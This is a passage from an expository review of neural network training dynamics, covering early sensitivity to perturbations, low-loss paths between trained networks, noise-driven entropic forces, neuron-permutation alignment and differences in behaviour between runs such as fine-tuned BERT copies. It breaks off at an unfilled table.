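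Both papers report that a tiny disturbance can redirect a run at the start of training, and that for ResNet-20 this sensitivity fades within a few hundred steps. Zhou and colleagues describe this change as a switch between two phases, while Kwok and colleagues found that stability kept rising throughout training. These descriptions are compatible, because a disturbance of one fixed size can stop redirecting runs at a particular moment even if stability rises smoothly.

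The VGG-16 result is harder to reconcile with the forks, because VGG-16 was stable from step 1,000 to continuing noise, a much stronger disturbance. Zhou and colleagues measured test loss instead of classification error, which may explain part of the difference.

Zhou and colleagues also followed the tangent kernel, as Fort and colleagues had. For kernels K₁ and K₂ from two moments in the same run, they used the distance

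S = 1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

which is 0 when the kernels differ only in overall size. The kernel changed a great deal before the turning point. Afterwards it kept changing, but its distance from a reference kernel, taken at step 2,000 or later, rose for a while and then levelled off. The kernel behaved like an arrow that keeps moving but stays inside a narrow cone, so Zhou and colleagues call this the cone effect.

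*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), an earlier workshop version, contrasts this with Fort and colleagues' account, in which the kernel is roughly fixed in the second phase. Zhou and colleagues also froze the kernel at different points in a 10,000-step run. Freezing later generally gave better accuracy, as in Fort and colleagues' version of this test. This held even after step 2,000, so the network still learns useful features inside the cone.

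The levelling-off is weaker evidence that something confines the kernel, because random jitter around a fixed kernel would also make the distance rise and then stay constant. Freezing later helps, which shows that the changes are not all jitter, but it doesn't show what would happen if something pushed the kernel out of the cone.

### Sensitivity later in training

Training does not always become stable so early. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At various points, they disturbed a copy of the model once, then continued training the copy and the original on identical batches. A relative change of 10⁻⁵ to the weights at step 2,000 altered 36% of the model's top choices for the next token (a word or piece of a word) within 200 steps, while the average loss hardly changed. On a set of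 200 commonsense questions, 28 answers changed, but the gains and losses cancelled out and accuracy stayed at 56%. The same disturbance at step 4,000 changed none of these answers.

Across three seeds, the most sensitive of the tested points fell between steps 1,500 and 3,500, well after the start. Sensitivity closely followed the learning rate. Over ten points in one run, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the copies' updates had separated 200 steps later. Liu and colleagues also found that disturbing Adam's running averages of past gradients had about as much effect as disturbing the weights. They did not measure barriers, so the copies may have given different answers while in the same basin.

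Kwok and colleagues lowered ResNet-20's learning rate steadily after the warm-up, so part of the later gain in stability may come from smaller steps. Smaller steps can't explain the early gain, because the learning rate was still rising at step 125. Zhou and colleagues also saw their turning points while the rate was constant.

Summers and Dinneen trained ResNet-14 without any randomness for a number of epochs before letting the runs differ. When the noise began after 50 of 500 epochs, the finished networks varied in accuracy nearly as much as when it was present from the start. In the fork experiments, similar networks committed to a basin far earlier than epoch 50. If this network had also committed by then, its basin did little to determine which examples it would get right.

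Disturbing the training rule instead of the weights gives a pattern closer to the ResNet-20 one. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studies networks that memorize their training data long before they generalize to new examples. In 70 runs on three tasks, the experimenters applied a pulse of weight decay and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the pulse. The barrier between the two runs was generally lower when the pulse began later.

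### Disturbing networks to build ensembles

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks and works better if they make different mistakes. Kwok and colleagues averaged the outputs of each original ResNet-20 and its disturbed copy, and measured how much their last hidden layers differed in representing the same images. Earlier and larger disturbances made the representations differ more, and pairs that differed more formed more accurate ensembles.

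For networks trained from scratch, deliberately disturbing training offers little that a new seed doesn't. Summers and Dinneen found that averaging two networks from runs that differed by one bit raised accuracy by 1.82 points, the same gain as averaging two networks with different seeds. Kwok and colleagues expect deliberate disturbances to be more useful for fine-tuning, where every network starts from the same trained weights and there is little variety among them, but they saw no benefit in the image transformers they fine-tuned.

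## Why does a network stay in its basin when low-loss paths lead out?

By halfway through training, only a large disturbance can send a network to a different basin. Curved paths of low loss lead around the barriers between basins, and networks keep moving after they have fitted their training data, so the height of the loss alone does not explain why they stay. One explanation, proposed in 2025, is that training noise pushes networks back because the loss landscape curves more steeply along the way out.

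### Paths around the barrier

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, no better than random guessing. They then replaced the line with two straight segments that meet at a movable bend. They repeatedly picked a random point on this path and used the gradient of the loss there to move the bend and lower the loss. Along the final path, training loss and test error were nearly constant from one network to the other.

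Many low-loss paths exist. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks both started with the bend at the midpoint and finished with their bends 29.6 units apart, although the networks themselves were only 50 units apart. The path also passes through networks that behave differently from those at its ends. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, an ensemble of one end and a network 40% of the way along the path was as accurate as an ensemble of the two ends.

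Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found the same thing using a method from chemistry called the nudged elastic band. It starts with a chain of networks, called pivots, spaced evenly along the straight line between two trained networks. The trained networks stay fixed, while the pivots between them move downhill on the loss, but only perpendicular to the chain. If they could also move along the chain, they would slide away from the stretch where the loss is highest, which the method has to measure.

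The original method joins neighbouring pivots with imaginary springs to keep them evenly spaced. Draxler and colleagues found no spring stiffness that worked everywhere, so they respaced the pivots at every step instead. They also occasionally measured the loss between neighbouring pivots and inserted a new pivot where the loss rose too far above the level expected from those two. After 14 rounds, the chain had bent around the barrier. The search takes about as much computation as training the network once.

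The table compares the trained networks with the worst points on the paths between them. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. DenseNet is another deep image classifier.

| Network | Task | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
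| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.30 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

These barrier heights are upper limits, since a better search might find a lower path, and they are not quite zero. The loss on the ResNet-20 path reaches twice the loss at its ends, and a training run drops below that level only at epoch 104 of 136.

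Draxler and colleagues suggest that the paths exist because large networks have spare capacity. Suppose that two hidden units, A and B, have to swap roles. Without a spare unit, one of the roles must go unfilled partway through the swap. With an unused third unit, C, the swap need not raise the loss. First, C's incoming weights change to match B's, which has no effect while C's output is switched off. C's output then gradually replaces B's. B can now take on A's role, which frees A to take over B's old role from C. The spare hidden unit in the two-unit network of the first section connected its solutions in a similar way. The argument fits the finding that wider and deeper networks had lower-loss paths, but this illustration does not prove the explanation for networks trained on real images.

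*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* later reported low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match images to captions. Moving all the layers at once failed for these models, so the search moved them in groups, in an order that depended on how data flows through the network.

### Networks keep moving

A network might stay in its basin because training stops moving it. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) tested this by training networks at a constant learning rate long after they had fitted their training data. The weights kept drifting at or near the bottom of the loss landscape. Progress slowed during training, apparently because more and more directions became flat rather than because the networks had to cross barriers.

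In *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, Wei and Schwab (2019) copied a network at thousands of points along a training run and trained each copy to low loss using gradient descent without minibatch noise. They then joined each trained copy to the next with a straight line in weight space. After the first few epochs, the loss stayed close to zero along the whole chain, for both a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. A run can therefore move a long way through a connected low-loss region while the network's performance on new images changes.

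A network may fail to reach another solution partly because the low-loss region has so many dimensions that a random walk would seldom follow one particular path through it. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, argue that a force also pushes the network back.

### How noise can produce a force

They call this force entropic, a term from physics for forces that arise from random motion instead of from differences in energy. Their example is a particle in a valley with the shape

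V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

The valley floor runs along y, at x = 0, and is perfectly level. The function g(y) is the curvature of the valley's sides, which can be gentle in one place and steep in another. Noise of temperature T shakes the particle in both directions while it rolls downhill:

dx/dt = −g(y) x + noise and dy/dt = −½ g′(y) x² + noise

Suppose that the particle jitters across the valley much faster than it drifts along it. At each y, the average of x² then settles at T/g(y). Putting this into the second equation gives the average push along the valley:

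−½ g′(y) · T/g(y) = −d/dy [ (T/2) ln g(y) ]

The particle therefore moves as if the level floor had a height of (T/2) ln g(y). Di Carlo and colleagues print this as T ln g(y), because their calculation drops the ½ from the formula for V. The direction of the force is the same in both versions.

The push exists because noise keeps the particle a little way up the sides of the valley. From there, the slope leads mostly back towards the floor, but also slightly towards where the valley's sides are gentler. This second component points the same way on both sides, so it does not average out.

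In the long run, the share of time spent at each y is proportional to e^(−height/T), which here equals 1/√g(y). A place with four times the curvature therefore gets half as much time. If there are n steep directions and the curvature changes equally in all of them, the share is proportional to g(y)^(−n/2). With 20 steep directions, fourfold curvature multiplies the share by 4^(−10), or about one millionth. A moderate rise in curvature across many directions can therefore act as a barrier, even though the loss on the floor never rises.

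These odds don't depend on the temperature. More noise strengthens the push and the random motion equally, so it changes how quickly the particle reaches the gentle stretches but not the share of time it spends there, although without noise there is no push at all.

Unlike the noise in the simpler model, real minibatch noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves more. Wei and Schwab had worked out this case earlier. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, the average of x² is about η/(2B) everywhere, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. The effective height is then η/(4B) times the sum of the curvatures, instead of T/2 times the sum of their logarithms. Training still drifts towards regions of lower curvature, but the one-in-a-million figure comes from the simpler model and is not an estimate for a real network.

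Noise may not always push networks towards flatter regions. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) proposes that training tends towards solutions where the gradient fluctuates least, and uses this to explain why networks sometimes move towards sharper regions.

### Curvature along real paths

Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and used the elastic-band method to find paths between them. The loss fell slightly just inside each end of the path and was nearly flat in between. Both the largest curvature in any direction and the sum over all directions rose steeply towards the interior. The drop in loss does not explain this, since the curvature kept rising after the loss had levelled off.

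They then placed networks at points on one of these paths and trained them further. Ordinary training soon carried the networks off the path in other directions, so after every 15 steps the experimenters moved the weights back to the nearest point on the path. Doing this after every step would have removed the effect, because the force depends on several steps of jitter away from the path.

The networks drifted back to the nearer end of the path, and those that started farther from it took longer. On the last stretch, the loss rose slightly as they approached the end. The slope of the loss can't explain this last movement, which makes it the best evidence for a separate force.

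The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected of a force that comes from noise. But the time it took grew roughly exponentially with the batch size. Both versions of the theory above predict a force proportional to 1/B, so doubling the batch size should only double the time. Adam and gradient descent with momentum produced a stronger drift than plain gradient descent.

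Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the fork experiment with ResNet-20, and measured both loss and curvature along the straight line between the trained copies. For early forks, the loss varied more along the line than the curvature did, measured by the ratio of highest to lowest value. For later forks, the loss barrier had nearly disappeared, but a bump in the curvature remained. A ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. Two copies can therefore share a basin, in the sense that almost no loss barrier separates them, and still have a ridge of higher curvature between them. The ratios do not show which force is stronger at a given time, because doubling the loss and doubling the curvature need not push a network equally hard.

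These experiments cover only image classifiers on two small datasets. The elastic-band method minimizes loss but not curvature, so it may have missed a flatter path. The endpoints also had 200 epochs of noisy training to reach a flat region, while the pivots between them had about 25. A search that penalized both loss and curvature would show how much of the rise in curvature along the path is unavoidable.

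A larger gap is that the experimenters kept returning the networks to the path, so the results show a force only along that path. An unconstrained network can move in many other directions, and nobody has measured the force along all of them. The force also weakens as the learning rate falls. Near the end of a typical schedule, a network may stay where it is mainly because its steps are tiny. Raising the learning rate again would strengthen the force, but it would also make the network wander more.

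### What selects the first region

Forces of this kind may explain why a network stays in a region, but not how it got to that region instead of another. In at least one simple case, the starting weights fully determine which region it reaches. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) studied a "student" network that learns to copy a fixed "teacher" in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*. Each hidden unit in both networks squares its input, and the output is the average of the squares. Rotating the student's hidden units among themselves leaves its output unchanged, so the perfect solutions form a continuous family. With six student units and three teacher units, this family has 12 dimensions.

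Let ρ be the table of overlaps between the student's weights and the teacher's, with one row for each student unit and one column for each teacher unit. Bocchi and colleagues prove that training never changes the quantity

S = ρ (ρᵀρ)^(−1/2)

If the teacher has only one hidden unit, ρ is a single column and S is its direction, ρ/|ρ|. In general, S describes the orientation of the overlaps but not their size. Each value of S corresponds to exactly one perfect solution, the one closest to the starting weights.

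The reason S stays fixed is clearest during the long plateau before the student learns anything useful. All the overlaps are tiny then and grow exponentially at the same rate, so their proportions do not change. The final solution is therefore settled while the student is still performing badly. The weights of the two-unit network likewise grew in length without turning.

The proof assumes very small steps, a fresh example at each step and a very large number of inputs. The solutions it covers also all compute the same function, so the choice between them has no effect on behaviour. A nearest-solution rule is unlikely to hold for ordinary classifiers. Under such a rule, two almost identical starts would normally lead to almost identical solutions, but in ResNet-20 a tiny change to one initial weight produced a barrier between the resulting solutions.

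The starting point has less influence when training is noisier. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits and made copies at many points along each run. They finished training each copy on the full dataset at every step, which removes minibatch noise, so the copy descended into whichever valley the run occupied when the copy was made. To decide whether two copies had reached the same valley, they compared which test images each one got wrong.

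Copies taken early in the run often ended in different valleys. Later copies ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss, until a point after which all copies made much the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues call this point freezing. In most settings, it came by the time the network first classified every training image correctly.

They then varied the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each combination. The ratio η/B is a rough measure of how noisy training is. After adjusting for step size, noisier runs froze later. They also reached flatter solutions that were more spread out.

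Yang and colleagues reproduce this in a model with two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other. Early in training, noise moves the run back and forth between them, and the run leaves the sharper valley more easily. As training proceeds, the ridge between the valleys grows and both valleys flatten. Flatter valleys produce less noise, so the run stops moving between them, most often ending up in the flatter one. On this account, the same bias toward low curvature that could hold a network in place late in training would also help determine its region earlier.

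The experiment measures when a run's mistakes stop changing, which may not be when the barriers between forked copies vanish. Test accuracy also varied only slightly across the settings, so which valley a run ended up in made little practical difference here.

### How the optimizer changes the region

The idea that early settings steer the rest of a run is older. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, started from the observation that curvature tends to rise early in training. With full-batch gradient descent at learning rate η, it can rise only to about 2/η, above which the steps overshoot. A learning rate of 0.001 allows a curvature of about 2,000, while 0.01 allows only about 200. Minibatch noise lowers the limit further. Jastrzębski and colleagues call the moment when a run first reaches its limit the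 break-even point, and argue that the run then stays in regions that are no steeper.

Their experiments agreed with this. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 passed through regions with higher curvature and noisier gradients at the lower learning rate than at the higher one, even when they compared the runs at equal training accuracy. They did not test for barriers between the finished networks, so the result does not show that the learning rate determines which basin a network ends up in.

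Changing the optimizer can have a larger effect. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four types of small network on handwritten digits, using either minibatch gradient descent or a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of the curvature to choose its steps. They searched for curved, low-loss paths between solutions from the same method. The quasi-Newton solutions were further apart and had higher barriers between them, even when both methods stopped at the point of lowest test loss. When training continued, the quasi-Newton method reached much lower training loss but did worse on new images. It also used the whole dataset at every step, so we can't separate the effects of using curvature and having no minibatch noise.

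*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, with a newer one, Muon. AdamW is Adam with a separate weight decay. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the strength of the different components of every update. Earlier theory shows that if training converges with weight decay of strength λ, no single weight can exceed 1/λ in size under AdamW, and no component of a weight matrix can be stronger than 1/λ under Muon.

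For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Zhang and colleagues prove that all the zero-loss solutions within either limit are connected if the layer is wide enough. Zero-loss paths also join the AdamW set to the Muon set, whether or not the two overlap, which depends on the data and the weight decay. This can fail in a very narrow network. They construct an example with two hidden units in which every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least ½.

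They also trained small versions of the language model GPT-2, with 30 to 50 million weights, on about a billion tokens. To join two models, they first reordered and rotated parts of one to match the other, then trained a path with a single bend between them, as Garipov and colleagues had. For models trained with the same optimizer, the loss barrier along the straight line after matching was 0.18 to 0.45, depending on the optimizer and the text. Along the bent path, it was 0.01 to 0.06.

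A low-loss path also led from an AdamW model to a Muon model. The loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and did not exceed 3.55 at the reported points in between. The structure of the weights changed steadily along the path, with the stable rank, a measure of how many components of a weight matrix contribute substantially, rising from 61 to 140. The models in the middle work about as well as those at the ends, although neither optimizer typically produces models like them. In large networks, then, two optimizers can settle in different parts of the low-loss region even when no high barrier separates those parts.

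## Are different basins the same solution with its neurons reordered?

Neuron order explains part of the difference between basins. A network's neurons have a vast number of equivalent orderings, and which one a run ends up with is random. Reordering one network's neurons to match another's often removes most of the barrier between them, and in very wide networks it can remove all of it. But the aligned networks are not copies of each other, and reordering did not lower the barriers between the runs that Kwok and colleagues separated with a tiny disturbance.

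### Swapping two neurons

Take a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = b₁ ReLU(a₁x) + b₂ ReLU(a₂x)

With a = (1, −1) and b = (1, 1), one unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones, so the output is |x|. Swapping the two units along with their connections gives a = (−1, 1) and b = (1, 1), and the output is still |x|. Halfway between these two networks, a = (0, 0) and the output is zero for every input. Suppose the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with desired output 1. The mean squared loss is then 0 at both ends and 1 at the midpoint, so a barrier of 1 separates the network from a reordered copy of itself.

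The same swap works in any layer. If W₁ holds the weights into a layer, W₂ the weights out of it, and P is a matrix that reorders the units, then replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the function unchanged, as long as any constants added at the units move with them. A layer of n units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings, or about 3.6 million for ten units, and the counts for different layers multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for ResNet-50 at about 10^55,109.

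### The single-basin conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that these orderings account for the barriers between independently trained networks. They proposed that if the network is wide enough, most solutions that gradient descent finds can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They set aside the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units because training tends to balance the weights, whereas it is equally likely to reach any ordering.

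If this is right, much of what a run settles early is which neuron learns which feature. Early noise might determine whether neuron 12 or neuron 40 learns to detect a certain edge, and forks would then have a barrier between them even though the finished networks detect the same edges. Training would still fix the final region early, but the choice of region would matter much less for behaviour.

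Entezari and colleagues could not search all the orderings, so they tested the conjecture indirectly. Using more than 3,000 trained networks, they found that the barriers between independent runs were similar to the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single run. This is weak evidence for deep networks, because their barriers between independent runs had already levelled off near their maximum, where almost any bad mixture of weights would give a similar barrier. Entezari and colleagues also proved the conjecture for wide networks with one hidden layer, but only for random weights before training.

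### How to match the neurons of two networks

A direct test needs a way to find a good ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues compared three.

Activation matching runs both networks on the same examples and records each neuron's outputs. Within a layer, it scores every possible pair of neurons, one from each network, by how similar their outputs are. It then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is a standard assignment problem that fast algorithms can solve exactly, and each layer can be solved separately.

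Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the ordering π of network B that brings its weights closest to those of network A:

minimize ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖²

Two neurons are a good match if they have similar incoming and outgoing weights. Reordering one layer also rearranges the weights into the next, so the layers can't be solved separately. With two or more hidden layers, finding the best ordering is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore hold every layer but one fixed, solve the assignment problem for that layer, move on to another, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes, but it can miss the best ordering.

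The third method trains the neuron ordering to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It gave the best results but required by far the most computation.

Weight matching seems to depend on a small part of the network. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) found that the method lines up the strongest components of the weight matrices, according to a summary by Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. Yunis found that forked copies in one basin also share strong components of this kind.

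### Width and normalization

On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues removed it for ResNet-20, but only when the networks were much wider than the standard version. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

A barrier that remains after reordering does not refute the conjecture, because a better ordering might exist. Ainsworth and colleagues say that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. However, they constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. Gradient descent would not normally find these, so a single basin, if there is one, is a property of the solutions that training reaches and not of the whole landscape. Zhan, Li and Wu analyse how the barrier after reordering depends on width for networks with one hidden layer trained to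 copy a teacher network, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*.

Results for ordinary ResNets were at first contradictory. An earlier matching method had left a barrier of 16 percentage points between two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, even though it was more flexible than reordering. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, traced the problem to the size of the signals inside the mixed network. Suppose that two matched neurons have outputs X₁ and X₂ with equal variance and correlation r. In the first layer, the mixed neuron's output before the ReLU is their average, which has variance

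Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + r) Var(X₁)

Matched neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging them reduces the variance of their output by 30%. If every layer lost the same share, only 8% of the variance would be left after seven layers. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but measurements agree with the trend. In the last layers of a mixed ResNet-50, the variance had fallen more than tenfold, so the neurons' outputs barely changed from image to image.

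The repair rescales and shifts each mixed neuron so that the mean and spread of its outputs match the average of the two original neurons. At the midpoint between two aligned ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original networks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from under 1% to 56.5%, which still left a barrier of 20 points. Doubling the network's width cut the barrier to 13 points.

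The contradiction came from the type of normalization, the step that keeps signals at a steady scale. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced the usual batch normalization with layer normalization. Batch normalization uses stored values when the network is tested, while layer normalization recomputes the scale for each input, which limits the loss of variance. In ResNet-20s eight times the standard width, the midpoint reached 90.3% accuracy with layer normalization and 32.3% with batch normalization. After the repair, the accuracies rose to 93.2% and 94.4%, respectively.

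The repaired midpoint no longer lies on the line between the two networks, because rescaling changes its weights. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the original conjecture.

### One ordering for a whole run

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) distinguish weak and strong versions of the conjecture in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. The weak version allows a different ordering for every pair of networks. The strong version gives each network one ordering that works with all the others at once, as a single shared basin would require. They argue that the earlier experiments supported only the weak version, because those experiments aligned networks in pairs.

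To test the strong version, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, reordered the neurons of A and B to match C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider, but stayed much higher than when they aligned A and B directly. The strong version may hold for networks far wider than these, or the matching may have been too imprecise to show it.

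They also found that the neurons that correspond at the end of training already correspond early on, which bears more closely on early commitment. They trained two VGG-16 networks from different random weights, found an ordering that aligned the finished networks, and applied it to saved copies from earlier in the same runs. Without reordering, the error barrier between the finished networks was about 70 percentage points. With the same ordering applied throughout, the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training.

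The ordering found for the original networks also aligned their forks, when the forks were copied after about epoch 5 and finished training under new noise. Forks of a single network made from about that epoch on also had no barriers between them. Some of this is expected, since late copies share a basin with the original, but it fits the idea that neurons' roles are among the things that become fixed when a run commits to a solution.

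These experiments also showed that weight matching can miss an ordering that works. It failed to align the partly trained networks when applied to them directly before about epoch 80, even though the ordering from the end of training would have aligned them. It also failed on heavily pruned networks, although the ordering from their unpruned versions aligned them well. Deleting the smallest weights didn't harm the matching, but deleting weights at random did, so the method may work only once training has produced enough large weights.

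### Rotations in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have symmetries beyond reordering neurons. Each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Outside the layers, the only nonlinear step applied to this list is a normalization that depends on its length, though some versions need a small rewriting of the weights to take this form. Rotating the list doesn't change its length, so the model computes the same function if every layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. There are infinitely many such rotations, including reorderings as special cases. Swapping attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words or image patches, also leaves the function unchanged.

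Theus and colleagues first aligned pairs of small transformers by weight matching, including a rotation, and then trained the alignment to lower the loss of mixtures of their weights near the midpoint. Every candidate alignment preserves each model's function, so it changes only where the models sit in the loss landscape. For image transformers on CIFAR-10, the trained alignment removed the loss barrier completely, but a barrier of 0.45 remained when they allowed only reorderings of the residual stream. For small GPT-2 language models, the barrier was 0.41 with the trained alignment and 1.58 with only reorderings.

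Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied a similar method to published models that others had trained independently. They added symmetries within each attention head and transformed both models instead of one. The table gives loss barriers for two of Theus and colleagues' small models and two of Li and Shen's larger ones. Pythia is a family of language models.

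| Model | No alignment | Weight matching | Best trained alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, books | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large image transformer, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia with 1 billion weights, Wikipedia text | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Weight matching was useless for the large models, but a better search found alignments with low barriers. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models reaches no alignment that transforming one could not. Yet transforming both cut the barrier for a Pythia model with 160 million weights from 0.27 to 0.18. That improvement came entirely from an easier search, so at least part of the earlier barrier was due to a failure to find the right alignment. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, which is about the same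 size as the largest of them, so scale alone does not determine the result.

### Connected networks can still be different

Two networks can have a zero barrier after alignment without being the same solution. The correlation of 0.4 between matched neurons is evidence of this, because exact relabelled copies would have a correlation of 1. Jordan and colleagues also aligned two networks trained on different halves of CIFAR-100, where each half drew most of its images from a different 50 of the 100 classes. Many mixtures of the two had a lower loss on the full test set than either network, because the networks had learned different things and the mixtures kept some of both.

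*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports a small peak in accuracy near each end of the line between two aligned networks trained on the same data, but not at the midpoint. In ResNet-20s sixteen times the standard width, a mixture of 90% of one network and 10% of the other was 0.18 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the nearer network alone. The gain was tiny but consistent over 50 pairs. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, and neither did moving towards the other network without aligning it first. Mixing a network with an exact copy of itself would change nothing, so the aligned networks must still differ.

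Very wide networks can have no barrier between them even without reordering. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) explains that this can happen when each network's weights barely respond to the other's features. The two computations then run side by side in the mixed network, which is in effect an ensemble, with an output proportional to a weighted sum of the two networks' outputs. The signals shrink with every layer, but multiplying the final output by a constant corrects this without changing any predicted label.

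For narrower networks, Ito and colleagues look for an ordering of the neurons that keeps the two networks' computations apart, whereas ordinary matching looks for one that lines them up. Their method can merge a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing by adding their weights, even though the two are clearly different solutions. A low barrier in a wide network can therefore mean that the network has room for two solutions.

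### Runs that start from identical weights

Kwok and colleagues tested a simple explanation for the butterfly effect in training, suggested by the conjecture, that a tiny disturbance at the start might only change which neuron takes on which role. They applied weight matching to their finished pairs of ResNet-20s, and it did not lower the barriers between the networks in each pair.

They conclude that the disturbed runs probably learned different functions. Weight matching usually lowers the barrier between networks with different initial weights at least somewhat, even where other methods do better, but it had no effect on the barrier between the disturbed runs. They also compared last hidden layers in a way that ignores the order of the neurons, and pairs with higher barriers were less similar. Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on many images after a one-bit change, which also suggests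 different functions, because reordering neurons alone doesn't change any predictions.

Alternatively, a suitable ordering may exist that the algorithm missed. Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely but cannot rule it out. Their ResNet-20 was far narrower than the networks in which reordering removes barriers completely, and Li and Shen's results show that weight matching can fail badly even when a good alignment exists. However, the failures that Sharma and colleagues documented were in partly trained or pruned networks, and Kwok and colleagues' networks were neither.

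The comparison with differently initialized networks may also be less informative than it seems. Matching has a lot to correct in those networks because their neurons start in unrelated orders, whereas two copies of one network start with their neurons in the same order. If most neurons keep their roles during training, matching can improve little, and the remaining barrier may be the same kind that survives alignment in any narrow network. Comparing the barriers left after matching in both cases, using networks of the same size, would test this.

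There is strong evidence that the disturbed runs differ in function, and reordering alone can't explain that difference. It is less clear whether the functional differences cause the barrier, because wide networks that have learned different things can have no barrier between them once aligned. Repeating the disturbance experiment in a much wider ResNet, with a trained alignment instead of weight matching, would help show whether they do.

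## Do runs that end in different basins behave differently?

Runs that end in different basins can behave differently, although an ordinary test may not show it. In the clearest case, 100 copies of an early language model scored almost the same on the task they were trained on. But they fell into two groups separated by loss barriers, and the groups made different mistakes on unusual sentences. Later studies of language-model pre-training found large differences between runs with different random seeds, but most did not check whether the runs lay in different basins. Image classifiers from different basins perform almost equally well, at least on images like those they were trained on.

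### One hundred copies of BERT

Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and for some years it was the usual starting point for text classifiers. Engineers fine-tuned it, which means they trained the pre-trained model a little further on a particular task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies all started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top.

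The copies behaved similarly on new MNLI examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed so that shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. HANS includes pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words even though the first does not imply the second. The only possible answers are implied and not implied, so guessing would score 50%.

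| Pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
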